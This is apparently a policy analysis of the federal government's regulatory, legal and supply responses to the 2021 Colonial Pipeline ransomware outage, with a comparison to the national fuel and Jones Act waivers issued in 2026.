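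FERC was more cautious two months after the Colonial outage. On 26 July 2021, airlines and the Reno-Tahoe airport authority asked it to give jet fuel priority on a pipeline to Reno, Nevada (FERC (2021)). FERC concluded that this could disrupt gasoline and diesel shipments, and instead called a conference of the pipeline's users. S&P Global (2021) reported that FERC ultimately declined to act. An order to Colonial would have involved a similar trade-off, because sending more gasoline to the Carolinas would have left less for places farther north.

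A priority order also works only if the pipeline is running. In 2016, FERC held that it could not make Enterprise resume a service it had abandoned, even though abandoning it had broken a settlement with shippers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Holds That Removing Distinct Petroleum Products from Transportation Service* (2016). That case concerned a permanent change, but it suggests that FERC would have struggled to order Colonial to restart.

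Colonial Pipeline moved little fuel during the outage, and said it was giving priority to markets that were short of fuel or had no other supply line. It was working with the Energy Department to identify them, it said. FERC might have ordered the same thing, but because Colonial was already doing it voluntarily, an order would have mattered only if the company and the department had disagreed.

### Staffing rules and safety orders

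PHMSA gave Colonial the only relief that applied directly to the pipeline. Federal rules require a pipeline company to ensure its workers are qualified for their tasks, and to test them for drugs before hiring and at random afterwards. In its *Notice to Colonial Pipeline* (2021), issued on 9 May, PHMSA said it did not intend to enforce these rules against Colonial for work on the response to the attack.

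The rules themselves remained in force. If Colonial could not comply, it had to tell a PHMSA regional director and document each instance. It still had to use "trained, non-impaired workers" and remained responsible for operating safely. The relief lasted 14 days, and PHMSA could withdraw it sooner.

The notice made it easier to staff pipeline sites for manual operation. Colonial could bring in people whose paperwork was incomplete, but it still needed people who knew how to run the equipment. The notice probably had little effect on supply, since manual operation never restored more than a small part of the normal flow.

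PHMSA's stronger powers are mainly for stopping dangerous pipelines. It can order a company to shut down, inspect or repair a line that is or would be hazardous to people, property or the environment, and can do so without a prior hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. Since 2016 it has also been able to impose emergency restrictions on several operators at once if it finds an imminent hazard.

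The operator often stops the flow before the regulator gets involved. When Colonial's pipeline leaked in North Carolina in 2020, an employee confirmed the spill at 6:42 p.m. and the control centre began shutting down Lines 1 and 2 in the area a minute later, according to a PHMSA document published by the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality. PHMSA later proposed a safety order.

If PHMSA had found a hazard when it reviewed Colonial's restart plans, it could have blocked the restart or set conditions, such as a lower pressure, but the government had no obvious way to speed up a slow restart.

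### Security directives and the Defense Production Act

TSA can issue a security directive without the usual public comment if it decides that transport security requires immediate action. The directive expires after 90 days unless a government oversight board ratifies it. During the outage, TSA could arguably have required Colonial to check its control network in a particular way before restarting, but it did not.

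A 2007 law required TSA to issue pipeline security regulations if it judged them appropriate. The Congressional Research Service noted that TSA and the industry had long considered them unnecessary because companies already ran voluntary programmes. TSA had also told Congress that cyber threats were emerging much faster than the government could write rules.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, is broader. Under Title I, the president can make companies fulfil certain orders before others and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. The president has delegated these powers to several departments, including Energy for energy supplies and Transportation for civil transport. In January 2001, the Clinton and Bush administrations used the Act to keep natural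 gas flowing to a California utility when suppliers feared it could not pay.

In May 2021, the government might have used the Act to make US tankers carry fuel to the East Coast. Refusing a Jones Act waiver could not force them to do so. The government might also have given Colonial priority for replacement computer equipment.

Using the Act to force a restart would have been harder to justify. Title I does not expressly mention restarting a pipeline, though its power to allocate facilities might have covered it. Officials would also have needed their own grounds for believing a restart was safe. Colonial could have challenged the order in court, and it expected to restart within days anyway.

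### The takeover question

By 12 May, one in ten filling stations in Washington had no gasoline. A reporter asked Buttigieg whether the administration was discussing taking over the pipeline if Colonial could not restore the flow. "I've not heard anything along those lines," he replied, according to the White House transcript. He said the government was working with the company and offering technical support, advice and relaxed rules.

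Buttigieg did not say whether the government had the power to take over the pipeline. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who seized Colonial without a statute clearly authorizing it would have faced the same objection.

A takeover would also have depended on the staff who were already trying to restart the pipeline. It could have saved time if managers had been refusing to run a line their engineers considered safe, but there is no evidence that this happened.

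### The ransom payment

The administration also left the ransom decision to Colonial. Neuberger told reporters on 10 May that such payments were typically a private-sector decision and that the administration had not offered the company further advice. Colonial had paid two days earlier. Blount later told senators that the decision to pay was his. The company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and received a tool for unlocking its files. It is unclear how much the tool shortened the outage.

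The FBI discourages ransom payments because they reward criminals and do not guarantee that victims will recover their data. No general federal law prohibited them in 2021. The Treasury could penalise a company for paying someone under US sanctions, but DarkSide, the group behind the attack, was not on the sanctions list. In June, the Justice Department recovered 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom, worth about $2.3 million by then because bitcoin's price had fallen.

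The case for government involvement was arguably stronger for the ransom payment than for the restart, because officials could see without understanding Colonial's pumps that paying might encourage attacks on other companies. However, if they had forbidden the payment and repairs had then taken longer, drivers in the Southeast would have suffered much of the harm.

### Emergency orders for electricity

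The government has more direct powers over electricity companies. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order them to generate, deliver or transmit power in an emergency. Like FERC when it issues pipeline priority orders, the secretary can act on her own initiative, without notice or a hearing. But FERC's pipeline power mainly concerns who gets served first, rather than the supply itself.

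Congress added a second power in 2015. If the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary can order grid owners and operators to protect or restore the system. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. If the attackers had hit an equally important part of the grid, Granholm could have had the power to give its operator orders.

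The comparison has limits. A grid connects many power plants, so an order to one can make up for the failure of another, but Colonial had no such substitute. An order also cannot make a damaged power plant or pipeline work.

A power meant for emergencies can also become routine. In May 2025, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to keep a Michigan coal plant running past its planned closing date, then renewed the order. Critics argued that there was no real emergency and that customers would bear the cost. A similar law for pipelines would need a clear test for when an emergency has ended.

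### Who should decide on a restart

Colonial knew far more about its pipeline than any federal agency did. To restart it, staff had to bring pumps back into service across thousands of miles, and a mistake with the pressure could have ruptured a line. Officials would have had to rely on Colonial's engineers to tell them that a restart was safe, and until 12 May the company was not ready to say so.

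A restart order would also have raised the question of who would pay for any damage. If the pipeline had leaked or the attackers had interfered with it, Colonial could have blamed the government. The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order. That protection would have made it easier for Colonial to cooperate, but people harmed by a spill might have found it harder to get compensation.

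However, drivers, filling stations and fuel suppliers bore much of the cost of the shutdown, and pipeline companies often limit their liability for delays. For example, the Enterprise tariff that the National Propane Gas Association attached to its 2014 request excluded liability for delays unless Enterprise's sole negligence caused them. A company with such terms has good reason to fear a spill more than a shortage, although it loses revenue every day its pipeline is idle.

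A power to order a restart would be most useful against an operator that could run its pipeline safely but chose not to, perhaps because it could not bill its customers. The evidence does not suggest that Colonial was in that position. A right to inspect the control network and check the company's timetable would have been more useful in May 2021, when officials relied on what Colonial told them.

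The government had little practical alternative to indirect measures for restarting the pipeline, but it had more choice in other matters. It could have issued a priority order without waiting for a shipper, set security conditions through TSA, or tried to direct US tankers under the Defense Production Act.

### The 2022 penalty notice

On 5 May 2022, PHMSA proposed to fine Colonial $846,300 over its preparations for manual operation, according to Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The agency's rules require companies to have and test an internal communication plan for running a pipeline by hand. PHMSA alleged that Colonial had not done so at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. It said the company's "ad-hoc approach" had created a risk to the pipeline and added days to the restart.

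Vinson & Elkins, a law firm, objected that the rule requires only a communication plan, not the ability to run a complex pipeline without its computerised controls, which nobody had shown to be feasible. The firm also argued that PHMSA had overlooked the safety benefits of shutting down when an attacker might seize control, and that the fine could discourage other companies from doing so.

The firm was right about the narrow wording of the rule, but its concern about discouraging shutdowns is less convincing. PHMSA criticized Colonial's preparations, and a company with a tested plan can still decide to shut down. It would also find out sooner how much of its system it could safely run by hand. The criticism was consistent with the relief of May 2021, when PHMSA relaxed its staffing rules to help with an emergency for which it later said Colonial had not prepared.

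The notice opened an enforcement case in which PHMSA sought $846,300, about a fifth of the ransom. Colonial could contest the allegations, so it may not have paid that amount. In January 2026, PHMSA proposed its largest penalty to date, $9.6 million, against Panther Operating Company (U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Record Fine Against Pipeline Operator* (2026)).

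### Pipeline cybersecurity rules since the attack

When the attackers struck, mandatory cybersecurity standards covered electricity companies but not pipeline companies. Congress had given FERC authority over the security of the grid in 2005, and FERC approved the first standards in 2008. Its chairman, Richard Glick, called for mandatory pipeline standards three days after the shutdown (Glick 2021, *Statement from FERC Chairman Richard Glick*). He said the grid standards provided a "floor" but did not guarantee security, according to S&P Global's *Colonial cyberattack stirs calls for federal pipeline oversight, reform*. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, thought it was too early to write rules because the details of the attack were not yet known.

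Soon after the outage, on 27 May, TSA issued a directive requiring critical pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator who was always available, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. A second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections against ransomware and a plan for recovering from an attack. In 2022, TSA replaced many of its detailed instructions with security outcomes that companies could achieve in their own way.

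These directives were meant to be temporary, but TSA has repeatedly extended them. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would require certain pipeline and rail companies to run cyber risk management programmes (TSA, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* still described the TSA rule as a proposal after the Coast Guard had completed its own rule for shipping. The directives continued in the meantime, and as of January 2026, a pipeline company that TSA designated as critical had to submit a cybersecurity plan for its approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026).

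Congress also passed a law in 2022 that will require critical infrastructure companies to report ransom payments to CISA within 24 hours, once CISA's rules take effect. The law does not prohibit them from paying. The pipeline directives require companies to prepare for an attack but similarly leave the restart decision to the operator.

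## What the measures did for supply and prices in May 2021

The government left the restart to Colonial, so its own measures should be judged by whether drivers could buy fuel sooner or more cheaply than they would have without them. The share of stations without gasoline kept rising for one to three days after most of the waivers took effect, and fell once the pipeline was running. Truckers carried more fuel over longer distances during the outage, and the relaxed limits on their hours probably helped. No study or audit appears to have estimated the effect of any single waiver.

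### Station outages by state

The outage figures come from GasBuddy, a smartphone app that helps drivers find cheap fuel. Its outage tracker relies on reports from consumers and gas stations, according to GasBuddy's *When a Hurricane Hits* (2024). Rutherford Source, a Tennessee news site that published the figures several times a day, warned that they might be out of date.

Bloomberg Government's *Gas Stations Run Dry as Pipeline Races to Recover From Hacking* (2021) reported that 7 per cent of Virginia's gas stations were out of fuel late on 10 May. This is not a true baseline, because it came a day after the trucking waiver, though hours before the first gasoline waiver. Tennessee's figure of 0.1 per cent the next day suggests that hardly any stations are out of fuel in a normal week.

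The later GasBuddy figures below come from news outlets that republished them. Fox Business' *Virginia, North Carolina, Georgia among hardest states hit with fuel outages* covers 11 May, CNN's *Gas stations in the Southeast run out of gas* covers the morning of 12 May, and WUSA9 covers what appears to be later that day. Fox Business' *Gas shortage* (2021) covers 14 May, and WWAY's *Gas Buddy estimates about half of gas stations in NC are still* (2021) covers the peaks and 17 May. Rutherford Source covers 19 May and provides two earlier figures for Tennessee, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) covers 21 May.

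| Stations without gasoline (%) | NC | SC | GA | VA | TN | FL | Measures and pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 7.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Longer trucking hours since 9 May; both gasoline waivers issued this day |
| 12 May, 7 a.m. | 24.8 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 15 | 2.8 | 4.2 | Ten states cleared to permit heavier trucks |
| 12 May, later | 65 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 19 | – | Restart begins at 5 p.m.; first Jones Act waiver that night |
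| 14 May, morning | 72 | 52 | 51 | 53 | 32 | – | Whole pipeline running and second Jones Act waiver granted the day before |
| Peak | 74.9 | 54.2 | 51.0 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 31.2 | |
| 17 May | 50.1 | 44.9 | 39.4 | 28.8 | 24.4 | 16.8 | Normal flow |
| 19 May | 42 | 38 | 35 | 22 | 21 | 14 | |
| 21 May | almost 33 | almost 33 | 30 | 17 | 16 | – | First foreign tanker unloads in New York |

The number of gas stations without fuel fell from 16,200 early on 14 May to 13,400 the next day, according to EnergyNow's *Massive replenishment begins to ease U.S. fuel shortages after hack* (2021). It was 11,667 on 17 May, according to Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High* (2021), and about 8,700 two days later. The Coastland Times' *Weekly gas price update for North Carolina* reported that by around 24 May, GasBuddy expected trouble only in a few pockets of Georgia and the Carolinas.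 The third gasoline waiver and the second tanker both came on 28 May, after most of the recovery.

EPA's first gasoline waiver allowed the sale of conventional gasoline in Washington, DC, from the morning of 11 May, but the city still had the worst outages. About 10 per cent of its stations were out of fuel on 12 May and 88 per cent late on 14 May.

These figures show the direction of change more reliably than its size. North Carolina's rate more than doubled on 12 May, and Tennessee's rose from 2.8 to 16 per cent between 7 a.m. and early afternoon. Stations can run dry that quickly in a panic, but some of the rise may have come from more user reports or a change in how GasBuddy calculated the percentages. Early on 12 May, when North Carolina's statewide figure was still 24.8 per cent, Convenience Store News gave 72 per cent for Raleigh. On 17 May, *Gas hits highest price in 6 years, fuel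 outages persist* (Thorbecke, 2021) put North Carolina at 57 per cent, 7 points above the figure in the table.

Large chains also did better than the average station. RaceTrac told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 85 per cent of its Georgia stores had fuel on the Monday after the restart. GasBuddy's figures implied that about 61 per cent of all stations in the state had fuel that day.

### Where the extra fuel came from

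The best evidence on trucks comes from *Truckers Shift to Overdrive During Colonial Pipeline Outage* (2021) by DTN, a company that sells fuel-market data. It tracks how much gasoline trucks loaded at wholesale terminals each day. In the Central Atlantic states, loadings reached their highest level in DTN's records early in the week of 10 May, as truckers took fuel south. Loadings at Charleston, a well-stocked port, more than doubled as trucks supplied North Augusta and other places that depended on the pipeline. Terminals on the Gulf Coast and in the Midwest were also unusually busy, partly because of long hauls into the Southeast and partly because of local panic buying.

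One distributor, Sun Coast Resources, had 75 trucks taking fuel from Alabama and Georgia to stations as far away as Virginia, according to EnergyNow. If each truck delivered 9,000 gallons a day, a high estimate for trips that long, the fleet moved about 16,000 barrels a day, or 0.6 per cent of Colonial's normal flow. The relaxed limits on drivers' hours would have sped up these trips, but the shortage already gave distributors a reason to make them.

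Truckers could do little where the terminals were empty. In Raleigh, loadings almost stopped on 12 May because the terminals had run out of gasoline. The same day, Patrick De Haan, GasBuddy's head of petroleum analysis, saw only "slight" outages at terminals and suspected that the real problem was a shortage of truck drivers, according to FreightWaves' *Diesel outages starting to rise in Southeast on back of Colonial closure*. Letting drivers work longer hours would have been the right remedy for such a shortage. The DTN figures suggest that his explanation could fit some cities but not Raleigh.

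Raleigh's loadings surged on 13 May, the day after the restart began, and on 15 May were 27 per cent above their pre-outage high. Across the Lower Atlantic, loadings on Sunday 16 May were only 10 per cent below weekday levels, compared with the usual 20 to 25 per cent, because many truckers worked on what is normally a day off. Some of those drivers might have run out of hours under the ordinary weekly limits. The trucking waiver may therefore have done more to distribute the pipeline's fuel after the restart than to replace it during the outage.

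There is less evidence about the gasoline waivers, but one case in Florida shows how they could have released fuel immediately. The state's agriculture commissioner said that a supplier, TransMontaigne, had been unable to meet the summer gasoline standards that took effect on 1 May, and Fox Business reported that the company had shut down as a result. EPA's second waiver allowed more volatile gasoline in part of Florida, so TransMontaigne might have been able to sell its fuel there. It is unclear how much fuel the company had or whether it used the waiver.

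Some fuel arrived by sea without a waiver. DTN reported imports reaching Norfolk and Charleston. Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* reported that barges also carried gasoline from New York Harbor to the Carolinas and Georgia, where it sold at a premium. Neither of the two foreign tankers with waivers went to the Southeast. Port capacity also limited supply. WTVD's *Half of NC gas stations without fuel* (2021) reported that Wilmington, North Carolina, had room for only two barges and that trucks faced long waits to load there.

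### Retail prices

Tsvetan Tsvetanov, an economist at the University of Kansas, and Srishti Slaria, a doctoral student there, studied the shutdown's effect on retail prices in an article for *Economics Letters*. They applied difference-in-differences to daily prices of regular gasoline in individual cities, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported*. This method subtracts the price change in comparison cities from the change in affected cities over the same days, which removes influences common to both groups, such as the recovery in demand as the pandemic eased.

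Researchers found that the shutdown raised average prices in the affected areas by about 4 cents a gallon. It had barely any effect until the very end of the six days before the pipeline reopened. Most of the increase came around and after the reopening, and it persisted.

Unadjusted prices rose much more. In the week to 17 May, GasBuddy's average rose by 15.4 cents in North Carolina and 6.4 cents nationally, a difference of 9 cents. In figures from the motoring group AAA, reported by Thorbecke, the difference was 13 cents. North Carolina was the worst-hit state and this was its worst week, so the average effect across the whole affected area could still have been smaller. Prices there also stayed high. GasBuddy's state average was $2.65 on 3 May, according to The Coastland Times' *Weekly gas price update for North Carolina* (2021), and The Coastland Times reported $2.86 for 1 June.

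A price increase of 4 cents understates the harm to drivers who could not find fuel. Officials warned stations against price gouging, and South Carolina's law against it was in force, so some stations may have sold out at prices that did not reflect the shortage. Georgia also suspended its gasoline tax of 28.7 cents a gallon through 15 May, Argus Media reported. The suspension could have lowered pump prices in one of the worst-hit states without adding any fuel.

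The study measures the effect of the shutdown with the waivers in place, so it does not show what would have happened without them. Prices may have risen only slightly because the waivers held them down, or because the outage was too short to raise them much.

### Wholesale markets and the 2016 shutdown

Wholesale prices moved even less. According to Argus Media, conventional gasoline in New York Harbor, priced before ethanol is added, rose by less than 3 cents a gallon and then fell by more than 7 cents when the pipeline restarted. Daily changes were small on the Gulf Coast, where unsold fuel might have pushed prices down.

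The leak that closed Colonial's gasoline line in September 2016 had a much larger effect than the 2021 outage. Gasoline futures rose 9 per cent in a week, mainly because of the closure, according to Fortune (2016). Oil & Gas 360's *Alabama's Pipe Problem Caused Crude and Gasoline Markets to Freak* reported that gasoline stocks in the Lower Atlantic states fell by a record 6 million barrels, from 28 million to 22 million. In 2021, stocks on the entire East Coast fell by less than 5 million barrels in the two weeks to 14 May.

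Argus Media attributes the weaker reaction in 2021 largely to changes in the market. Demand for space on Colonial had begun to fall below capacity in 2019, and the pandemic reduced it further. By 2021, most of the fuel on the pipeline went to the Southeast, while New York relied more on imports from Europe. The world also had more refining capacity than it needed. Gulf Coast refiners, who had dealt with a glut the previous spring, quickly cut production, stored fuel on ships or sent it elsewhere. Gulf Coast export loadings of gasoline and diesel averaged 1.56 million b/d in the first half of May, up from 1.31 million in April.

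The length of the outage probably mattered too. Argus Media says the gasoline line was down for six days in 2016, but other accounts say 12 days, about twice as long as the 2021 outage. EPA relaxed its gasoline standards in both years, so issuing waivers does not explain the difference.

Research on the 2016 leak supports the idea that alternative routes matter most. *Why Some Regions See Gas Price Surges After a Storm* (Chicago Booth Review, 2022) describes a study in which John Birge and three colleagues used price data to estimate how well different cities could obtain gasoline by other means. Prices rose most in Atlanta and Nashville, especially Nashville, which had no alternative. They rose much less in Columbia, South Carolina, apparently because it had other ways to bring in fuel. This suggests that a waiver should help most where a port, another pipeline or a stocked terminal is within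 reach.

### What officials claimed on 12 May

At the White House briefing on 12 May, a reporter asked whether the waivers were working and fuel was arriving. As evidence that the waivers were working, Regan said that states appreciated them and that suppliers could move fuel around the region more freely, according to the White House transcript. He did not say how much fuel had arrived. Buttigieg claimed an early effect only for the trucking waiver. He called the others "very new" and said he was waiting for feedback from companies and states.

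About a quarter of North Carolina's stations were out of fuel that morning. The next day about 70 per cent were, according to Reuters' *U.S. retail gasoline shortages worsen as pipeline attempts restart* (2021). Regan's claim was premature at best, though outages might have risen further without the waivers. Bloomberg's *White House Faces Rising Pressure as Gasoline Shortages Grow* had been more realistic about the gasoline waivers, saying it was unclear how much they could help without a major pipeline to carry the fuel and that they might be more useful after the restart.

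### Why the effects are hard to separate

The government introduced the trucking, gasoline and shipping measures within five days, often in the same states. On 10 May, panic buying pushed East Coast gasoline demand 32.5 per cent above the previous week's level, according to Fox Business, but by 15 May national demand was 12.6 per cent lower than a week earlier. Many drivers had already filled their tanks, which would have helped stations restock even without the waivers. The pipeline began to restart less than 24 hours after EPA issued its second gasoline waiver.

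Comparing states does not separate the effects of the measures from other causes. For example, the federal clearance for heavier trucks covered Virginia, North Carolina and Georgia, where outage rates had fallen from their peaks by 50, 33 and 23 per cent respectively by 17 May. Rates had also fallen by 46 per cent in Florida and 17 per cent in South Carolina, which did not have the clearance. Differences in ports, distance from refineries and local demand could easily outweigh the effect of the clearance.

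A proper evaluation would require records of which deliveries depended on a waiver. Logs of drivers' hours might have helped, but FMCSA had suspended the federal requirement to keep them. Estimating the effect of the gasoline waivers would require data on sales of gasoline that did not meet the normal summer rules, including how much butane suppliers had added. The Jones Act waivers are easier to assess because shipowners or operators had to report each voyage.

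Each measure's maximum possible contribution is easier to estimate. At full flow, Colonial would have carried almost 14 million barrels in the five and a half days its main lines were shut.

| Measure | Upper estimate | Share of lost flow | Could it help within six days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer trucking hours | 25% more local deliveries per driver, but no new fuel | None directly | Yes, from 9 May |
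| Longer hours and heavier loads | Just under 50% more gasoline per driver, but no new fuel | None directly | Yes, where states issued permits and trucks had room |
| Butane in all Lower Atlantic gasoline | 1.2 million barrels | 9% | Only where terminals already had butane |
| Two approved tanker cargoes | 0.6 million barrels | 4% | No |
| All eight cargoes Valero requested | 2.4 million barrels | 17% | No |

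Comparing butane with the pipeline's total lost flow understates its usefulness, because that flow included diesel and jet fuel. The consultancy FGE estimated that the East Coast lost about 1.2 million b/d of gasoline, or 6.6 million barrels over the outage, and butane could have replaced up to 18 per cent of that. But suppliers had less than a day to start blending before the pipeline restarted, whereas truckers had been allowed to work longer hours since the third day of the shutdown.

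## The same waivers on a national scale in 2026

The Colonial outage ended before the gasoline and shipping waivers had much time to work. In 2026, after a war with Iran drove up the price of oil, the federal government used both again, for months and nationwide. It later relaxed the limits on truckers' hours as well. Companies moved far more fuel under the waivers than in 2021, but the waivers made little visible difference to what drivers paid.

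### A price shock instead of a broken link

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated, and its attacks on tankers effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20.9 million b/d of oil, roughly a fifth of world consumption, had passed through the strait in the first half of 2025, according to EPA's *National Fuel Waiver to Create Single National Gasoline Pool* (2026), a 19 May letter renewing the gasoline waivers. According to American Action Forum's *The Jones Act Petroleum Waiver* (2026), the strait was still effectively closed on 2 September.

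Little of that oil had gone to the United States. In 2025 the country imported about 490,000 b/d of crude from the Persian Gulf, or 3 per cent of what its refineries used. US prices rose anyway, because American fuel sells on a world market and foreign buyers who had lost their usual supplies were bidding for it. Gasoline averaged $2.98 a gallon before the war and $3.91 on 12 November, according to AAA figures in MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026). Diesel rose from $3.76 to $6.10. Shepardson also linked the high diesel price to Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries.

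In May 2021 the Gulf Coast had more gasoline than it could ship, so any measure that moved some of it past the closed pipeline helped. In 2026 the main shortage was overseas. Letting a foreign tanker take Texas gasoline to New Jersey changes who gets the fuel but doesn't increase the total supply. Relaxing gasoline standards can add some fuel, because refiners can then use ingredients that the summer rules exclude. That addition is small compared with the loss of a route that carried a fifth of the world's oil.

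### One gasoline pool for the whole country

EPA issued its first broad waiver on 25 March, five weeks before the summer standards began to apply to refiners and terminals. Some parts took effect only on 1 May. The agency extended the relief on 30 April and again for 20 days from 21 May, and said it intended to keep renewing it until the emergency ended.

With these waivers, federal law allowed suppliers to sell gasoline containing 9 to 15 per cent ethanol at up to 10 psi anywhere in the country. EPA lifted the lower federal limits in smog-prone areas and restored the extra 1 psi for ethanol blends in states that had given it up. It also stopped enforcing "boutique" fuel rules, the special standards that some states set for all or part of their territory, but states could still enforce them.

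As in 2021, the purpose was to let suppliers move gasoline between fuel areas, but the 2021 ceiling was 13.5 psi. Since 10 psi was already the usual summer limit for ethanol blends, the 2026 change mattered mainly in places with stricter limits and for sellers of E15.

The blending rule applied earlier to the 2021 waivers gives an idea of how much gasoline the higher limits could add, if a terminal starts at the old limit and adds butane until it reaches 10 psi:

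| Previous limit with ethanol | Butane in the final mixture | Extra gasoline |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 psi (reformulated gasoline in 2021) | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 9 psi (no ethanol allowance) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10 psi (most conventional areas) | None | None |

The national gain would therefore have been well below the 5 per cent that Regan claimed for butane in 2021. E15 could also have added some volume, but only at stations equipped to sell it. EPA made blending easier by waiving a testing requirement for companies that monitored the mixture with an in-line analyser, and it let them report up to a month's production as one batch.

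The 2026 terms also let gasoline stay on sale until it ran out if it had entered a pipeline, or a refinery had certified it, before the waiver expired. Shippers therefore did not have to worry about late deliveries, a concern that may have prompted EPA's third waiver in 2021.

EPA went further in August, ending the summer blend requirement almost four weeks early and extending the E15 waiver through 15 September, according to AgWired's *EPA Extends Waiver for E15 Through September 15* (2026). Scripps News' *EPA will loosen summertime fuel emissions rules to increase the US gas supply* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 August.

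The harm to air quality is harder to dismiss than in 2021 because the 2026 waiver lasted throughout the high-ozone season. The lower ceiling on vapour pressure would have limited the extra vapour from each gallon, but the waiver loosened the rules most in places with stricter limits, which generally had them because their smog was worse.

### How far the legal tests stretched

The Clean Air Act limits a fuel waiver to the smallest area necessary. EPA applied that limit in 2021 to leave out part of Florida, but in May 2026 Administrator Lee Zeldin certified that the smallest area necessary was the entire country.

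That finding has some logic, because a world oil shock affects every state and any exception would create another boundary for fuel to cross. But the effects were uneven. In his letter, Zeldin cited the West Coast, which had been importing gasoline and jet fuel from Asian refineries that depended on Middle Eastern crude. He did not explain why areas with better supplies needed the same relief. If a global price shock always justifies a national waiver, the area limit does little to restrict waivers in that kind of crisis.

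A sudden war meets the Act's test of an unforeseeable cause about as well as the ransomware attack did, but that becomes harder to argue with each renewal, because the continuing closure is easier to foresee. By 19 May, 80 days into the war, the Energy Information Administration was forecasting that most trade and production patterns would not recover until late 2026 or early 2027.

Zeldin also cited the loss of refining capacity since 2020 and President Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency in January 2025, 13 months before the war. These could help explain why the country had little spare fuel, but they are poor evidence of an unforeseen event. In the letter, EPA acknowledged that it was using its discretion to find supply inadequate in "a particularly unexpected and extreme form of disruption".

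EPA gave more evidence than in 2021, when its letters contained no stock figures. It noted that US gasoline stocks had fallen by 4.1 million barrels in a week and were 5 per cent below their five-year average. Some of the other figures were old. The refinery utilisation rate of 90.8 per cent was for the week ending 6 March, ten weeks before the letter.

High prices are not a legal ground for a gasoline waiver, and EPA based its finding on inadequate supply. According to AgWired, the August action was also meant to lower prices. The two aims are compatible, since a larger supply should reduce prices somewhat, but an agency that wants cheaper gasoline has a reason to find supply inadequate.

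Repeated waivers had already become normal before the war. The Act limits each waiver to 20 days, and the summer rules run for 138 days, from 1 May to 15 September. EPA therefore kept renewing its E15 waiver, issuing seven each summer from 2022 to 2025.

### Eleven months without the usual shipping rules

The Jones Act waiver began on 17 March. The Department of War, as the Defense Department was now called, requested it under section 501(a), the military route, and Homeland Security granted it. Companies no longer had to seek permission for each cargo, as Valero and Citgo had in 2021.

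| Period | Products covered | Permission for each voyage |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March to mid-May | 619 categories | No |
| Mid-May to 16 August | More than 600 | No |
| 17 August to 15 November | 237 or 228, depending on the count | Yes |
| 16 November to 14 February 2027 | Same scope | Yes |

The change in August followed criticism from US shipping companies, shipbuilders and members of Congress. *DHS Extends Jones Act Waiver Again and Adds Substantial Procedural Requirements* (Pribyl, Tenev and colleagues, 2026) describes the new process. A company that wants to use a foreign ship must send the government details of the vessel, cargo and dates. The Maritime Administration then asks US shipowners whether they can do the job, and they normally have 24 hours to reply. The Department of War uses the answers to decide whether the waiver applies.

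The company must also explain how the voyage serves national defense, before it begins and again in a report due within ten days after it ends. The 2021 application form had no question about this. Pribyl and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, warned clients that boilerplate explanations might not be enough. The government also removed coal, methanol, lubricating greases and many industrial chemicals from the list, but kept oil, fuels, natural gas and fertilizers.

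The waiver was due to expire on 15 November. The American Maritime Partnership wanted it to lapse, Schuler (2026) reported on 4 November in *Maritime Industry Urges Trump to Let Jones Act Waiver Expire November 15*. Trump instead extended it for another 90 days and kept the August checks in place (Schuler, 2026, *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*). Companies can now load cargo until the end of 14 February 2027, almost 11 months after the waiver began. The civilian route, which Homeland Security used for Colonial, allows no more than 45 days.

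### What the foreign ships carried

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, used the Cato Institute's count of voyages to report how much fuel foreign ships carried from the Gulf Coast in the first 160 days. Dividing each total by 160 gives a daily rate to compare with the usual flow. The Forum's figures for 2025 cover refined petroleum products.

| Destination | Barrels in 160 days | Barrels per day | Usual flow by water, 2025 | Usual flow by land, 2025 |
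|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast | 19.3 million | 121,000 | About 840,000 b/d | 2.7 million b/d |
| West Coast | 15.5 million | 97,000 | About 35,000 b/d | 219,000 b/d |
| Puerto Rico | 6.2 million | 39,000 | – | None |

Even with months to take effect, the blanket waiver did not make tankers a substitute for the pipeline. Over 160 days, foreign ships' deliveries to the East Coast averaged about 5 per cent of Colonial's flow of 2.5 million b/d, or one typical tanker cargo every two and a half days. At this rate they would have delivered about 660,000 barrels during the five and a half days that Colonial's main lines were shut in 2021, slightly more than the two cargoes that Homeland Security approved that year.

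The waivers mattered more where no pipeline exists. In April and May, ships carried nearly 9 million barrels of crude and conventional fuels from the Gulf to the West Coast, more than in the previous five years combined. Puerto Rico received 0.8 million barrels of propane from the Gulf Coast, over twice what the mainland had sent in the past 20 years, because no ship that meets the Jones Act's requirements can carry it there.

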